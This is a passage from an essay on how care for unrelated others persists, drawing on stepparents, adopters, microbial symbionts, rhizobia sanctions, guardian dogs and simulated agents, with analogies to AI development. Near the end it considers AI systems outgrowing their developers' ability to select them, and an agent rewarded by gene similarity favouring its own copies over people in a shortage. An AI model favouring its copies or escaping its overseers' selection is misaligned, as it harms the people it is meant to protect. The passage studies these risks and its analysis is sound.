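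Yet the killings differed. Eight of the 15 killings by stepfathers arose from a conflict with the child, usually because the man wanted to stop it crying or to punish it. None of the 13 killings by single fathers did, and most of those men also killed themselves or tried to. If a violent character explained the whole effect, we would expect some of the single fathers to have killed in anger at the child too. The numbers are small, but they fit Daly and Wilson's idea that the man's relationship with the child makes a difference.

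Temrin also describes research on men with police records for domestic violence who had both stepchildren and biological children in the family. Their odds of assaulting a stepchild were twice their odds of assaulting a biological child. Because every man had a violent record, this is better evidence than a comparison between different kinds of household. It suggests that stepparenthood itself increases the risk, but by far less than a hundredfold, at least for assaults by violent men.

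The child's age is another point of dispute. Nobes and colleagues argue that relatedness doesn't change as a child grows, so its effect should be as strong at ten as at two. Daly and Wilson had predicted a decline, because an infant demands the most from a reluctant carer. In their earlier study, young children living with a stepparent were 40 times as likely to be registered victims of serious abuse as those living with both birth parents, and the ratio fell to about 10 for children aged 11 to 17. Daly and Wilson also reject the idea that stepfathers merely missed the period when parents bond with a baby. In a Trinidadian village, stepfathers who had lived with a child from birth were more hostile to it than those who arrived later.

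### Adoptive parents

Adoptive parents are usually no more closely related to their children than stepparents are, but the two groups treat their children very differently. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) used a national survey of young American schoolchildren to compare how much different types of family invested in them. Families with two adoptive parents invested the most, but once the researchers adjusted for these parents' higher income and education, adoptive and biological two-parent families invested about the same amount.

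So relatedness can't fully explain how stepparents behave. Daly and Wilson never claimed it did, and they list several reasons to expect little abuse by adopters. Agencies screen applicants and turn away many who might exploit or harm a child. Adopters are usually better off, and they set out to become parents, whereas a stepparent has usually fallen in love with an adult who already has a child. Adoption of strangers through agencies is also too recent for selection to have shaped how people respond to it.

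This selection of adopters limits what we can infer from their devotion. A thousand people chosen at random and made to raise a stranger's child would probably do it less well than a thousand couples who had waited years to adopt and passed an agency's checks. Adopters do show that full parental care doesn't require a genetic tie, pregnancy, or a partner who is the child's parent. They have the same capacity for attachment as other people, and they chose to direct it at the child they adopted.

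### A lifetime of care and the next generation

An adopter can remain a devoted parent for fifty years with no gain in evolutionary fitness, because the cues and commitments that sustain care usually accompany kinship but don't require it.

These carers are little help in judging whether the disposition to care would last over generations. A warbler that raises a cuckoo leaves no young from that nest, so the next generation inherits its feeding response from pairs that raised their own chicks. People inherit their capacity for parental love mainly from ancestors who cared for their own children, and an adopted child inherits it from its biological parents. In both species, care for unrelated young persists because selection for raising one's own young maintains the disposition behind both.

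AI systems have no offspring whose survival would favour caring parents, so something else would have to favour care for people in each new version, as adoption agencies do when they assess each new couple. Such screening doesn't depend on kinship, but it has to be repeated for every new carer, and the people doing it must be able to recognise a bad one.

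## Microbes that help a host

Kinship indirectly supports even the care that cuckoo hosts and adoptive parents give. But many bacteria, viruses and algae help a host of another species, and kinship with the host can't explain why. Shared fitness can explain it, and so can hosts giving more to the microbes that help them. Because microbes reproduce fast, researchers can remove either of these supports and measure how the helping changes. Microbes have no minds, so the results show how selection acts on helping, not how concern works in a mind.

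### How a microbe reaches its next host

Symbionts, which are microbes that live in or on a host, can spread in two ways, and many use both. In vertical transmission, the symbiont passes only to the host's descendants, as when an infected bacterium divides and both daughter cells carry the virus. In horizontal transmission, it moves to hosts outside that line of descent through contact, water or soil.

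A symbiont that spreads only vertically, from a host to its offspring, gains new hosts only when its host reproduces. In Roberts's condition for helping, sB > C, the symbiont's stake s in its host is therefore close to one, although its relatedness to the host is zero. Horizontal transmission lowers the stake because the symbiont can gain new hosts at the expense of its present one.

Suppose a mild virus leaves its host with ten offspring, while a harsh one, which uses more of the host's resources to make virus particles, leaves it with six. If the viruses spread only from parent to offspring, and every offspring is infected, the mild virus gains ten new hosts and the harsh one gains six. If the particles can also infect other hosts, and the mild virus infects two this way while the harsh one infects eight, the harsh virus gains more new hosts in total, 14 compared with 12.

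An AI model spreads horizontally in this sense, since its developer can supply it to new users however the earlier ones fared.

A symbiont that loses the ability to spread horizontally will probably not regain it. According to *The evolution of barriers to exploitation*, many more mutations can destroy that ability than can restore it. After the loss, selection removes the other traits that served horizontal spread and favours traits that benefit the host. The symbiont may eventually become a permanent part of the host's cells.

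### Experiments that changed the route

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how a virus's means of spreading affects the harm it does to its host. They used a filamentous virus of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Viruses of this type release their particles without killing the bacterium, and daughter cells inherit the infection, so the viruses can spread both to new hosts and to their host's descendants. The variants in the experiment slowed their host's growth to different degrees. The milder ones took over when the viruses could multiply only as their bacteria multiplied, but lost that advantage when the viruses could also infect fresh bacteria.

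Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, describe what happened when researchers gave such viruses a useful gene for antibiotic resistance, then let them pass only from parent cell to daughter cell. The viruses stopped producing particles. Some lost parts of their DNA and persisted as small loops inside the cell, and others inserted themselves into the bacterium's chromosome.

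Most jellyfish that host algae pick them up from the seawater. This theory predicts that such algae will exploit their hosts, but biologists have hardly ever found any that do. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, controlled how the algae spread. In one treatment the algae passed from parent jellyfish to offspring, and in the other they spread infectiously between hosts. The algae in the infectious treatment evolved to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and to leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less.

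So the algae could easily have become parasites in the sea, and something must usually prevent it. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm that algae did to their hosts and the algae's own fitness, which might be part of the reason they don't. An alga that stunts its jellyfish may leave itself less room to grow.

*Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in bacteria that live inside amoebae. When the bacteria had to reach a new host to survive, they became more infectious and more harmful. Part of the change was in how strongly they used the genes they already had.

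Antagonists can also evolve to cooperate. In his dissertation, *The evolution of cooperation and conflict, experimental model systems and theory*, Sachs put two antagonistic viruses through 50 cycles in which they infected the same bacteria, passed together to the daughter cells and then spread to new hosts. By the end, the viruses were packing both genomes into the same particles, and one had lost so many genes that it could no longer infect a cell alone.

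*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes an older case, in which bacteria accidentally infected a laboratory culture of amoebae, killing some and slowing the growth of the rest. The biologist Kwang Jeon kept the infected amoebae for five years without selecting for anything. By then they grew normally, though they carried as many bacteria as before. But when Jeon exchanged cell nuclei between infected and uninfected amoebae, he found that the hosts had changed too and now needed the bacteria. The infected amoebae were hardly better off than their uninfected ancestors, so a host's dependence on a symbiont is poor evidence that the symbiont has made the host better off.

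### When the prediction fails

Shapiro and colleagues' own experiment went against the simple theory. They grew a filamentous virus called M13 with *E. coli* in small wells, where it made the bacteria grow faster. Every day for 20 days they moved a sample to fresh medium. At the start of each day, none, 1 per cent, half or all of the bacteria had never been exposed to the virus, depending on the treatment. Each treatment had 18 populations.

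A virus that had to infect an entirely new set of bacteria every day did not change significantly, although it should have become more harmful. Infected bacteria evolved to grow significantly faster than those at the start only in the 1 per cent treatment. Twenty days may have been too short for harm to evolve. Shapiro and colleagues also point to newer theory in which some horizontal spread speeds up the evolution of helping, provided the traits that let a symbiont spread also benefit its host.

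The viruses that had evolved alongside their bacteria slowed the growth of the original strain, though their own hosts were thriving. Those hosts had probably evolved to tolerate them. The same virus therefore helped or harmed its host depending on which bacteria it was in.

Vertical transmission also failed to maintain the virus. The researchers could recover no virus from 15 of the 18 populations that received no new bacteria. A daughter cell sometimes gets no copy of the virus when its parent divides, and without new bacteria to infect, the virus has little chance to make up the loss. The daily hundredfold dilution allowed about 133 bacterial generations over the experiment. If 1 per cent of infected cells lost the virus in each generation, and the virus gave its hosts no advantage, only about a quarter of the cells would still carry it at the end. In a model without evolution, Shapiro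 and colleagues found that a helpful virus could die out even when more than 90 per cent of cells retained it. Even if shared fitness favours a helper, the helper can disappear when too many descendants fail to inherit it.

Competition inside the host also influences how much harm a microbe does, according to *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*. If two strains share a host, the one that takes more from the host may crowd out the milder one before the host reproduces, even though both would have done better in a healthier host.

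### Plants that cut off poor partners

In its summary of the grant for the jellyfish experiment, the National Science Foundation (2003) contrasts two explanations for why symbionts help their hosts. One is partner fidelity, in which the same partners stay together long enough for helping to benefit the helper. The other is partner choice, in which the host gives more to symbionts that help it, or penalises those that don't.

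Legumes such as peas, soybeans and clover are the main test of the second explanation. Their roots grow small lumps called nodules, which house soil bacteria known as rhizobia. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. The bacteria multiply in the nodule and return to the soil when the nodule dies.

Rhizobia have only a small stake in their plant. They don't pass into its seeds, and one plant may have many nodules containing different strains. A strain that fixes nitrogen helps the whole plant grow, which benefits competing strains in other nodules as much as itself. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* describes "cheater" strains that take the plant's carbon and multiply while putting less into fixing nitrogen. Selection would favour these strains unless the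 plant treated their nodules differently.

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans punish bacteria that don't fix nitrogen, a reaction biologists call a sanction. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that a normally helpful strain had no nitrogen gas to fix. They tried this on whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules. In each case the bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The plant probably does this by letting less oxygen into the nodule, as *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* also reports.

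The gas method used the same bacterial strain in both conditions, so the difference came from the lack of nitrogen and the plant's reaction to it. However, *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* points out that bacteria prevented from fixing nitrogen may not gain what a real cheater gains by fixing less. A real cheater might offset part of the penalty with the resources it saved.

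Sanctions can work even if the plant misses most of the poor nodules. Suppose a cheating strain, which fixes no nitrogen, would leave 20 per cent more descendants than a helpful strain if the plant didn't react, and that a sanction halves the cheater's descendants. If the plant sanctions a share q of the poor nodules, the cheater leaves 1.2 × (1 − q/2) descendants for each one that a helpful strain leaves. Selection favours helping when that number is below 1, which happens when q exceeds one third.

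One reason a plant may miss poor partners is that it may not sanction them individually. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, infected peas with pairs of strains that differed in how well they fixed nitrogen. The peas sanctioned whole nodules, not single bacterial cells, so a poor strain may get the same treatment as a good one in the same nodule. People who pay for an AI product made of several models have a similar problem, since they see the combined result and may keep rewarding a model that contributed little.

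A pea plant's sanctions against a mediocre strain also depend on whether the plant has a better one. Plants have other uses for the same defences, and *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a trade-off between sanctioning in nodules with mixed strains and defence against the plant's enemies.

Some biologists question how active the penalty is. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* states that legumes form more and larger nodules with the strains they prefer, but that it is less clear whether they penalise inefficient nodules. The number of bacteria in a nodule can also be a poor measure of a strain's reproductive success, because some rhizobia leave the nodule with enough stored energy to multiply up to threefold in the soil.

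### Clover after decades of fertiliser

In the late 1980s, researchers at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan began fertilising some clover plots with nitrogen, which reduced the plants' need for help from rhizobia, and left matching plots unfertilised. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues reported that rhizobia from the fertilised plots had become less helpful after about two decades. In a greenhouse, clover given these bacteria grew 17 to 30 per cent less than clover given bacteria from the unfertilised plots.

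The genes that rhizobia need to live with clover usually sit on a plasmid, a loop of DNA that can move between bacteria. Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016) studied 63 strains from these plots and note in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* that plasmids can evolve independently of the rest of the genome. A population of bacteria can therefore lose its helpfulness even if the same lineages survive.

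Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the plots after 33 years of fertiliser. They took 48 soil cores from six pairs of plots, mixed each with water and put a little of the mixture on week-old clover seedlings. The seedlings got no nitrogen fertiliser, so they relied on the bacteria for nitrogen. After eight weeks, those with soil from the fertilised plots had grown 55 per cent less above ground.

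In the fertilised plots, clover's usual partner was about a third as common relative to similar bacteria, and where it was rare, clover was less likely to form nodules. The bacteria that did get into nodules were also worse partners. A plasmid type already known to make bacteria poor partners was more than 28 times as common in nodules formed with the fertilised soil.

Bedwell and colleagues attribute about half of the lost growth to the rarer partner and half to the poorer plasmids. Their estimates, 0.44 and 0.25 standard deviations respectively, are closer to two thirds and one third, but the data are also consistent with an equal split. Only the change in plasmids is a decline in helpfulness, and the estimate of its effect is less certain (p = 0.069).

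A reduced need for help could cause that decline. *The role of microbial interactions on rhizobial fitness* describes how a legume stops forming nodules once the existing ones meet its need for nitrogen, which fertiliser can also meet. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports nodule changes that indicate sanctions in a small relative of clover. These changes occurred when the bacteria had a mutation that stopped them fixing nitrogen, when the air contained no nitrogen, and when good bacteria lived with a heavily fertilised plant. A plant with enough nitrogen may therefore withdraw support from helpful bacteria as well as from cheaters.

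In one experiment by Kiers's group, nitrate in the growth medium reduced the success of better and worse nodules in proportion. That would leave the helpful strain with the same relative advantage inside the plant. But the bacteria also live in the soil, and nodules would now provide a smaller share of their reproduction. Suppose a poor strain leaves 0.9 descendants in nodules for every one that a helpful strain leaves, and 1.02 in the soil. If nodules account for a share f of reproduction, the poor strain spreads when

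0.9f + 1.02(1 − f) > 1

which is true when f is below one sixth. If the poor strain had no advantage in the soil, it would still decline, though more slowly as f fell.

A plant that gets nitrogen from the soil might instead become less selective, sanctioning fewer poor nodules because it loses less by feeding them. In the earlier example, a fall in q from one half to one fifth would turn the cheater's 10 per cent disadvantage into an 8 per cent advantage.

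Mathematical models by Stuart West, Kiers and others predict that soil nitrogen will hardly affect the evolution of fixation. According to the 2020 study of cheaper nitrogen sources, those models assume that plants with plenty of soil nitrogen still consistently sanction even slightly worse strains, and few researchers have reported this. The study also cites field research in which crop management had little effect on how helpful rhizobia were, although the management changed the soil in other ways too.

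Clover may also have become scarcer. Fertiliser favours grasses and other plants that use soil nitrogen well, and these can crowd clover out. Most rhizobia would then go for many generations without entering a nodule, and selection for helping clover would weaken even if every remaining plant were as selective as before. Bedwell and colleagues leave this possibility open, along with weaker sanctions and competition from other soil bacteria. Their greenhouse test measured only the outcome of 33 years, so it can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to study clover growing on the fertilised plots and count how often good and poor strains enter nodules and how many descendants each leaves per nodule.

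## Livestock guardian dogs

A legume penalises poor nodules, so even bacteria with little stake in the plant benefit from helping it. Herders have deliberately done something similar with dogs. For more than 2,000 years, people in Europe and Asia have kept dogs that live among sheep or goats and drive off wolves, bears and other predators. Dogs are predators themselves, and some will chase or kill sheep if they get the chance.

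A guardian dog stays with the flock and works without orders. It should not chase the sheep, whereas a herding dog such as a border collie moves them by chasing, barking and biting on a handler's command. American sheep farmers began using guardian dogs in the 1970s, when federal rules restricted the poisons they could use on predators.

### Breeding and early rearing

Raymond Coppinger's group at Hampshire College bought working dogs in Italy, Turkey and Yugoslavia, bred from them and placed over 1,000 pups with farmers. *A decade of use of livestock guarding dogs* (Coppinger, Coppinger and colleagues, 1988) attributes the dogs' restraint toward sheep partly to breeding. Hunting is a sequence of actions, from stalking and chasing to biting and killing, that does not become fully functional in guardian breeds. The group suggests that selection for this restraint produced dogs that stay juvenile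 in some ways as adults. Such dogs also distinguish less sharply between their own species and others, so they treat sheep much like other dogs.

A guardian must also stay near its stock, which Coppinger and colleagues call attentiveness. In seven years of farmers' reports, the share of attentive dogs ranged from 49 per cent in one strain to 80 per cent in a crossbreed. The researchers consider attentiveness more important than aggression. A coyote that meets a dog beside the flock may sniff, posture, play or retreat, and any of these interrupts its hunt. Many good guardians were mild dogs, though some farmers with few or no losses still asked for a fiercer dog.

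Breeding makes attachment to sheep easier, but the pup still has to grow up with them. In a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, Green and Woodruff (1990) cite evidence that lasting attachments begin to form at three weeks of age, form most readily at six to eight weeks and level off by twelve. Costanzo, Thorne and Tomeček (2026) put the period at about 5 to 16 weeks in *Livestock Guardian Dogs*, their guidance for Texas ranchers. They advise ranchers to put one or two pups in a small pen with four to six calm sheep or goats, and to give the pups a feeding area that the stock can't enter. People should visit for short training sessions but not take the pups indoors. The dogs move to larger pens and pastures over the following months.

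An attachment formed this way can survive a long separation. Researchers at the US Sheep Experiment Station in Idaho kennelled their dogs during the winter and worried that the dogs would lose interest in sheep. Over ten years, nearly every dog they released went straight to look for the flock, even after up to six months apart.

The attachment also often does not extend to other animals. In 1983 and 1984, about 40 per cent of the Hampshire College dogs harassed wildlife or other farm animals, and a few dogs that were trustworthy with their own stock drove deer off the range. Costanzo and colleagues therefore recommend raising pups with several types of sheep and goat.

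Researchers disagree about how much breeding matters. Some Navajo herders use mongrels that don't come from a breeding programme, and Green and Woodruff attribute these dogs' success to how the herders raise them. But some pups from guardian breeds fail despite careful rearing. In a federal programme that placed 100 dogs with sheep farmers, about half of the Anatolian Shepherds and all three Kuvasz behaved unacceptably, although different people had raised them in different conditions. This points to inheritance, but less clearly for the Kuvasz, because they were littermates and had also spent their first weeks together.

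### Fewer losses, by an uncertain amount

Coppinger's group received 1,157 reports from farmers between 1980 and 1986. Predation had fallen in 64 per cent of the reports and had stayed the same or risen in 16 per cent; the other 20 per cent came from farms with no predation. In a 1986 comparison by 144 farmers who had had at least one attack before getting a dog, attacks fell for 77 per cent and stopped altogether for 53 per cent. On Oregon farms with about 105 sheep, average losses fell from ten animals to fewer than one. On ranches with about 644 sheep, they fell from 31 to 14.

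Green and Woodruff, in *ADC Guarding Dog Program Update*, rated 95 dogs from the federal programme. They judged 66 per cent good, 14 per cent fair and 20 per cent poor. In a separate survey of about 400 owners in 1986, 82 per cent considered their dogs an economic asset.

Most of these figures compare losses before and after a farmer got a dog. Andelt (1992), in *Effectiveness of LGDs for Reducing Predation on Domestic Sheep*, notes that the early research generally did the same. Farmers are likely to get a dog after a bad year, and losses would often fall the next year anyway. Attacks also vary by chance. Of 73 farmers who had no attacks before getting a dog, 12 had some afterwards. Most farmers in the federal programme also used other protection, such as electric fences, traps or night corrals, and only 7 of the 53 who still had dogs relied on the dogs alone. Gehring, VerCauteren and Landry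 (2010), in *LPDs in the 21st Century*, found few rigorous experiments.

The dogs probably reduce losses, because the drops in losses were often large and farmers reported similar results year after year. If predators had avoided the dogs only because the dogs were unfamiliar, we would expect the benefit to fade. But we can't tell from these reports how many sheep the dogs saved.

Recent studies provide more evidence about the dogs' behaviour than about livestock losses. Krueger, Camenzind and colleagues (2025), in *Guard dog behaviour (Canis lupus familiaris) towards various animal species and humans*, studied 113 dogs on 25 German farms. On five of the farms, they recorded how close the dogs stayed to the horses or goats they guarded, and found that the dogs preferred to be within one body length. In *Chicken's best friend*, a pilot study of free-ranging chickens, foxes killed no birds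 while dogs and electric fencing protected them, though the fence alone might have been enough.

### Roaming, rough play and killing

In the American records, some guardian dogs behaved as predators towards their livestock, although *Selection Signatures in Italian Livestock Guardian and Herding Shepherd Dogs* describes guardians as dogs that never do. The table shows how the two most common breeds in the federal programme performed.

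| Outcome | Great Pyrenees | Anatolian Shepherds | All breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 80% | 38% | 66% |
| Injured livestock | 24% | 73% | 40% |
| Killed livestock | 7% | 31% | 15% |
| Culled by early 1990 | 3% | 22% | 10% |

Most of the dogs that injured or killed livestock were adolescents. In *When Guardian Dogs Attack* (Ventiera, 2023), Bill Costanzo, lead author of the Texas guidance, says three quarters of the calls he receives are about dogs this age. These problems usually appear between 8 and 18 months, when young dogs chase sheep and chew their ears or tails. A large dog can badly hurt a lamb while playing.

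Deliberate predatory attacks seem to be much rarer. Costanzo recalled perhaps four cases in which a rancher had seen a guardian chase, seize and kill a lamb or kid. That is probably an undercount, since nobody watches most flocks all day. But guardians also eat afterbirth and dead lambs, so a dog standing over a carcass may not have killed the animal. Bad habits can also spread between dogs. Green and Woodruff describe a Great Pyrenees that learned from another guardian to kill lambs.

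Roaming leaves the flock unprotected and often kills the dog. In a 1986 study cited by Costanzo and colleagues, only 52 per cent of guardian dogs lived to age six. Accidents caused 57 per cent of the deaths, mostly after dogs left their owner's land, and culling caused another 33 per cent. Costanzo thinks weak attachment to livestock is one of the main causes of roaming. Farmers Hot Line (2026) reports that electric wire in the rearing pens and virtual-fence collars in training pastures drastically reduced roaming in Texas studies.

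Owners try to correct young dogs by scolding them within seconds of misbehaviour, tethering them or hanging a weight from the collar to slow a chase. They may also remove a lamb that the dog keeps pestering, or pen the dog with rams too big to bully. Dogs outgrow some of this behaviour, but most of Coppinger's farmers had little success correcting untrustworthy ones. Green and Woodruff's programme moved ten dogs to new homes because their work was unsatisfactory. Six failed again, two improved somewhat and two became good guardians. The programme moved three others because their owners had sold their sheep or no longer needed a dog, and all three did well.

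When correction fails, owners usually get rid of the dog. In the federal programme they culled ten, all between 10 and 23 months old. Cindy Benson, a trainer in Oregon, told Ventiera that 30 per cent of American guardians fail and that owners have most of these put down. She blames management for nearly all the failures. The large difference between breeds in the federal programme is evidence against this, but the 1986 survey found no difference in success between breeds.

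### What keeps guarding in the breed

A dog is not related to the sheep it guards, so guarding them benefits its lineage only through the owner, who feeds it and may breed from it or its relatives. The dog and the flock therefore have a kind of shared fitness, but it depends on the owner. UC ANR's *The Genetics of Livestock Guardian Dogs (Past and Present)* gives an imagined account of how this worked on the old seasonal migrations, in which herders noticed which dogs stayed with the flock and let them breed, while dogs that didn't work left no descendants.

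Many modern guardians never breed. Green and Woodruff recommend neutering females at about six months and males at about nine, partly because a female in heat or with pups isn't guarding. A neutered dog can still gain indirect fitness by helping to spread the genes it shares with its siblings. If it guards well, its owner may buy another pup from the same parents, which gives the breeder a reason to keep breeding from them.

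This support lasts only while guarding is worth paying for. Costanzo and colleagues estimate that a dog in its fourth year has to save about five lambs a year to cover its cost. Andelt cites older figures in which predators took 4 to 9 per cent of lambs in the western states. At those rates, predators would take five lambs from a flock with about 55 to 125 lambs. An owner with a smaller flock, or in a place without predators, would have little financial reason to keep even a devoted guardian.

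Buyers do much of the selecting, and they must choose a pup before it can show whether it will guard, so advisers tell ranchers to buy from parents that work with livestock. Macon and Whitesell (2020), in *Selecting a Livestock Guardian Dog Puppy*, say that pups with an inherited predisposition are more likely to succeed. Farmers Hot Line adds that a proven working line often matters more than a registered breed.

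Genetic evidence also suggests that a guardian's pedigree matters less than its performance. *Multiple ancestries and shared gene flow among modern livestock guarding dogs* (Coutinho-Lima, Dreger and colleagues, 2024) compared DNA from 304 guardians of 36 breeds with that of other dogs. It found signs of interbreeding with free-ranging dogs across Eurasia, and concluded that herders may not need to keep guardians from breeding with other dogs to preserve their guarding skills.

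The Kazakh Tobet, a guardian dog from Central Asia, is a possible counterexample. *Kazakh Tobet dogs in the genomic landscape* (Perfilyeva, Bespalova et al., 2025) reports that Tobets with working traits have become rare, and attributes this mainly to uncontrolled crossbreeding with other types of dog. But over the last century, Kazakh herders also gave up their nomadic life and sheep farming declined. Crossbreeding may do little harm while herders keep choosing the best workers, and much more once they stop. The study can't test this because it measured the dogs' genes and not how well they guard.

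### Guardians bred as pets or for show

We lack good evidence on whether pet and show lines have lost the ability to guard. Coutinho-Lima and colleagues raise the possibility, and found that guardians kept mainly as pets were more inbred than working ones, with an average inbreeding coefficient of 0.18 compared with 0.08. The pups of a brother and sister would have a coefficient of about 0.25. Inbreeding makes a line more likely to lose useful gene variants by chance, but it doesn't show that these lines have lost the ones behind guarding. The researchers say that answering this would also take tests of behaviour.

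Costanzo told the Noble Research Institute that pups with show or herding ancestry lack the instinct to guard, and that many of the dogs ranchers call him about have that ancestry. But he hears mostly about dogs that cause trouble, so we can't infer from his experience how often pups from show lines succeed.

The Great Pyrenees is a reason for doubt. Coutinho-Lima and colleagues describe the breed as mostly pets, with signs of recent inbreeding, yet 80 per cent of the Great Pyrenees in the federal programme were good guardians. Some of those pups may have come from working parents, and the programme ended more than thirty years ago. Even so, keeping many of the breed as pets evidently hadn't made the rest poor guardians.

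Theory doesn't predict a quick loss either. *Holding back the genes* argues that dogs bred for other qualities should keep their breed's typical behaviour unless selection acts against it, directly or through a linked trait, although chance can remove it from small lines. Pets seldom meet a flock, so their tendency to guard sheep has little effect on whether they breed, much as the tendency to feed larvae had little effect in No Care beetle mothers. But pet owners may prefer dogs that bark less and obey more, and breeding for this could indirectly weaken guarding.

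Separating working and show lines can change a breed's behaviour, as it has in German Shepherds, which aren't a livestock guardian breed. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, found two genetic groups among 373 dogs, one with more working titles and the other with more show titles. The working dogs were more playful, curious and fearless, and keener to chase. Show breeding had evidently not preserved the working temperament. We can't tell from this whether show-bred guardian dogs would guard worse, because a weaker urge to chase would be an advantage around sheep.

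### The breeder's power over the dog

Guardian dogs are good evidence that a strong animal can protect weaker ones of another species for years without being related to them. They also show that a third party can maintain that disposition over many generations. The sheep can't choose, correct or replace the dog, and they would be in serious danger if their owner lost control of it.

That owner is more powerful than the dog, decides whether it breeds and can usually tell within two years whether it guards well. AI developers have similar power over today's models, which is why some writers compare AI development with domestication. In Hinton's scenario, however, AI systems become more capable than the people they protect. People would then be in the position of the sheep, and could no longer count on being able to select AI systems the way an owner selects dogs.

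Even the breeder's advantage has limits. A rancher who finds a guardian dog beside a dead lamb often can't tell whether the dog killed it, though he understands dogs well and can examine the carcass.

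## Robots and simulated agents built to help

A rancher can choose a guardian dog's parents and early surroundings, but can't set how much the sheep matter to it. Researchers can set this in a simulated agent by deciding whether another party's welfare counts towards the agent's own payoff, and they can remove that link and run the same agent again. Such agents are far simpler than dogs, let alone the AI systems Hinton has in mind, but they allow cleaner comparisons than a breeder could make.

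### Robots that evolved to share

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in real animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated robots so that they could set these costs and benefits. Each group had eight small wheeled robots and eight food items in a walled arena. A robot that pushed an item to the white wall could keep the reward or share it, in which case the other seven robots split a separate reward equally. Thirty-three genes, random at the start, set the connections in each robot's neural network, and one output determined whether the robot shared.

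Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations, with higher-scoring robots more likely to pass on their genes. The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. Relatedness was 1 in groups of eight identical robots, 0 in groups of eight chosen at random, and near one quarter, one half or three quarters in mixed groups. The researchers ran 20 populations for each combination of these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit.

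Hamilton's rule, rB > C, predicts that sharing should spread when relatedness (r) is greater than the sharer's loss (C) divided by the others' gain (B). Sharing spread in every treatment where r was greater than C/B and fell almost to zero wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed on average near its starting level of one half but varied widely between populations, as expected if only chance was changing it. Unrelated robots hardly shared, even when they lost only a hundredth of what the others gained.

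Mutation kept the level of sharing slightly below 100 per cent even where the rule favoured sharing, and the shortfall was smaller where sharing had a larger advantage. Price's equation describes this balance between selection and faulty transmission.

The fit is close partly because Waibel and colleagues designed the losses and gains from helping to simply add up, which is the case where biologists agree that the classical rule works. But in nearly 60 per cent of the team's tests, the effect of one mutation depended on another, and the rule still predicted the outcome.

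*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes work by the same team in which robots could push small tokens alone or heavy ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which earned each robot the most, while related robots worked together on the heavy ones even though each earned less.

Selection can also produce robots that avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved for 500 generations with either a clone or a random stranger as a partner. Those paired with clones came to help often. The researchers measured how much the robots paired with strangers would help by accident by making their partners invisible to them. These robots helped even less when they could see their partners.

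### Agents rewarded for their relatives' success

Selection needed many generations to make robots act as if their relatives' success mattered. A designer can write the same concern directly into one agent's reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each learning agent a string of artificial "genes" and reward it for what other agents earn, in proportion to how many genes they share. If h is the share of matching genes, an agent's reward in a game with one partner is

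own payoff + h × partner's payoff

Suppose cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by C and raises its partner's by B. The agent's reward then changes by hB − C, so cooperating is worthwhile when hB > C. This is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness.

Rosseau and colleagues tested this in prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They used 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes, where each gene had two variants. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see their genes. Each agent learned to cooperate with opponents for which hB exceeded C. When given ordinary rewards instead, all the agents defected. In a second test, agents had to treat every opponent alike. They cooperated more when most opponents came from their own genetic community.

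The match with Hamilton's rule was almost guaranteed, because the rule follows from the reward the researchers wrote. The tests show that very simple learners can find the right behaviour by trial and error, but no agent in them reproduced, died or inherited anything. Rosseau and colleagues also propose rewarding agents for every time step in which carriers of their genes stay alive, or for an increase in the number of carriers. They have not yet tested these rewards, but plan to do so in Neural MMO, a computer game where agents forage and fight, and would also be able to reproduce.

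They expect agents in the game to cooperate widely while food is plentiful and to favour their closest relatives once it runs short. That would be a problem for a developer who tried to protect people by giving them an artificial set of genes that matched an AI system's by, say, 60 per cent. The system would match its own copies completely and would favour them in a shortage.

### Linking one agent's needs to another's

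Brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food with a neighbour through a mesh. Yoshida and Man built a minimal version of this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). One agent, the possessor, always has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other source of food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an unfed agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats.

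The possessor learns from a reward for reducing its "drive", a number that grows as its body moves away from its preferred state. In one condition, it knew only its own energy. In another, it could also observe the partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. In a third, which they call affective empathy, it couldn't observe the partner's energy, but half the partner's drive counted as its own:

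D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

A fourth condition combined observation and coupling.

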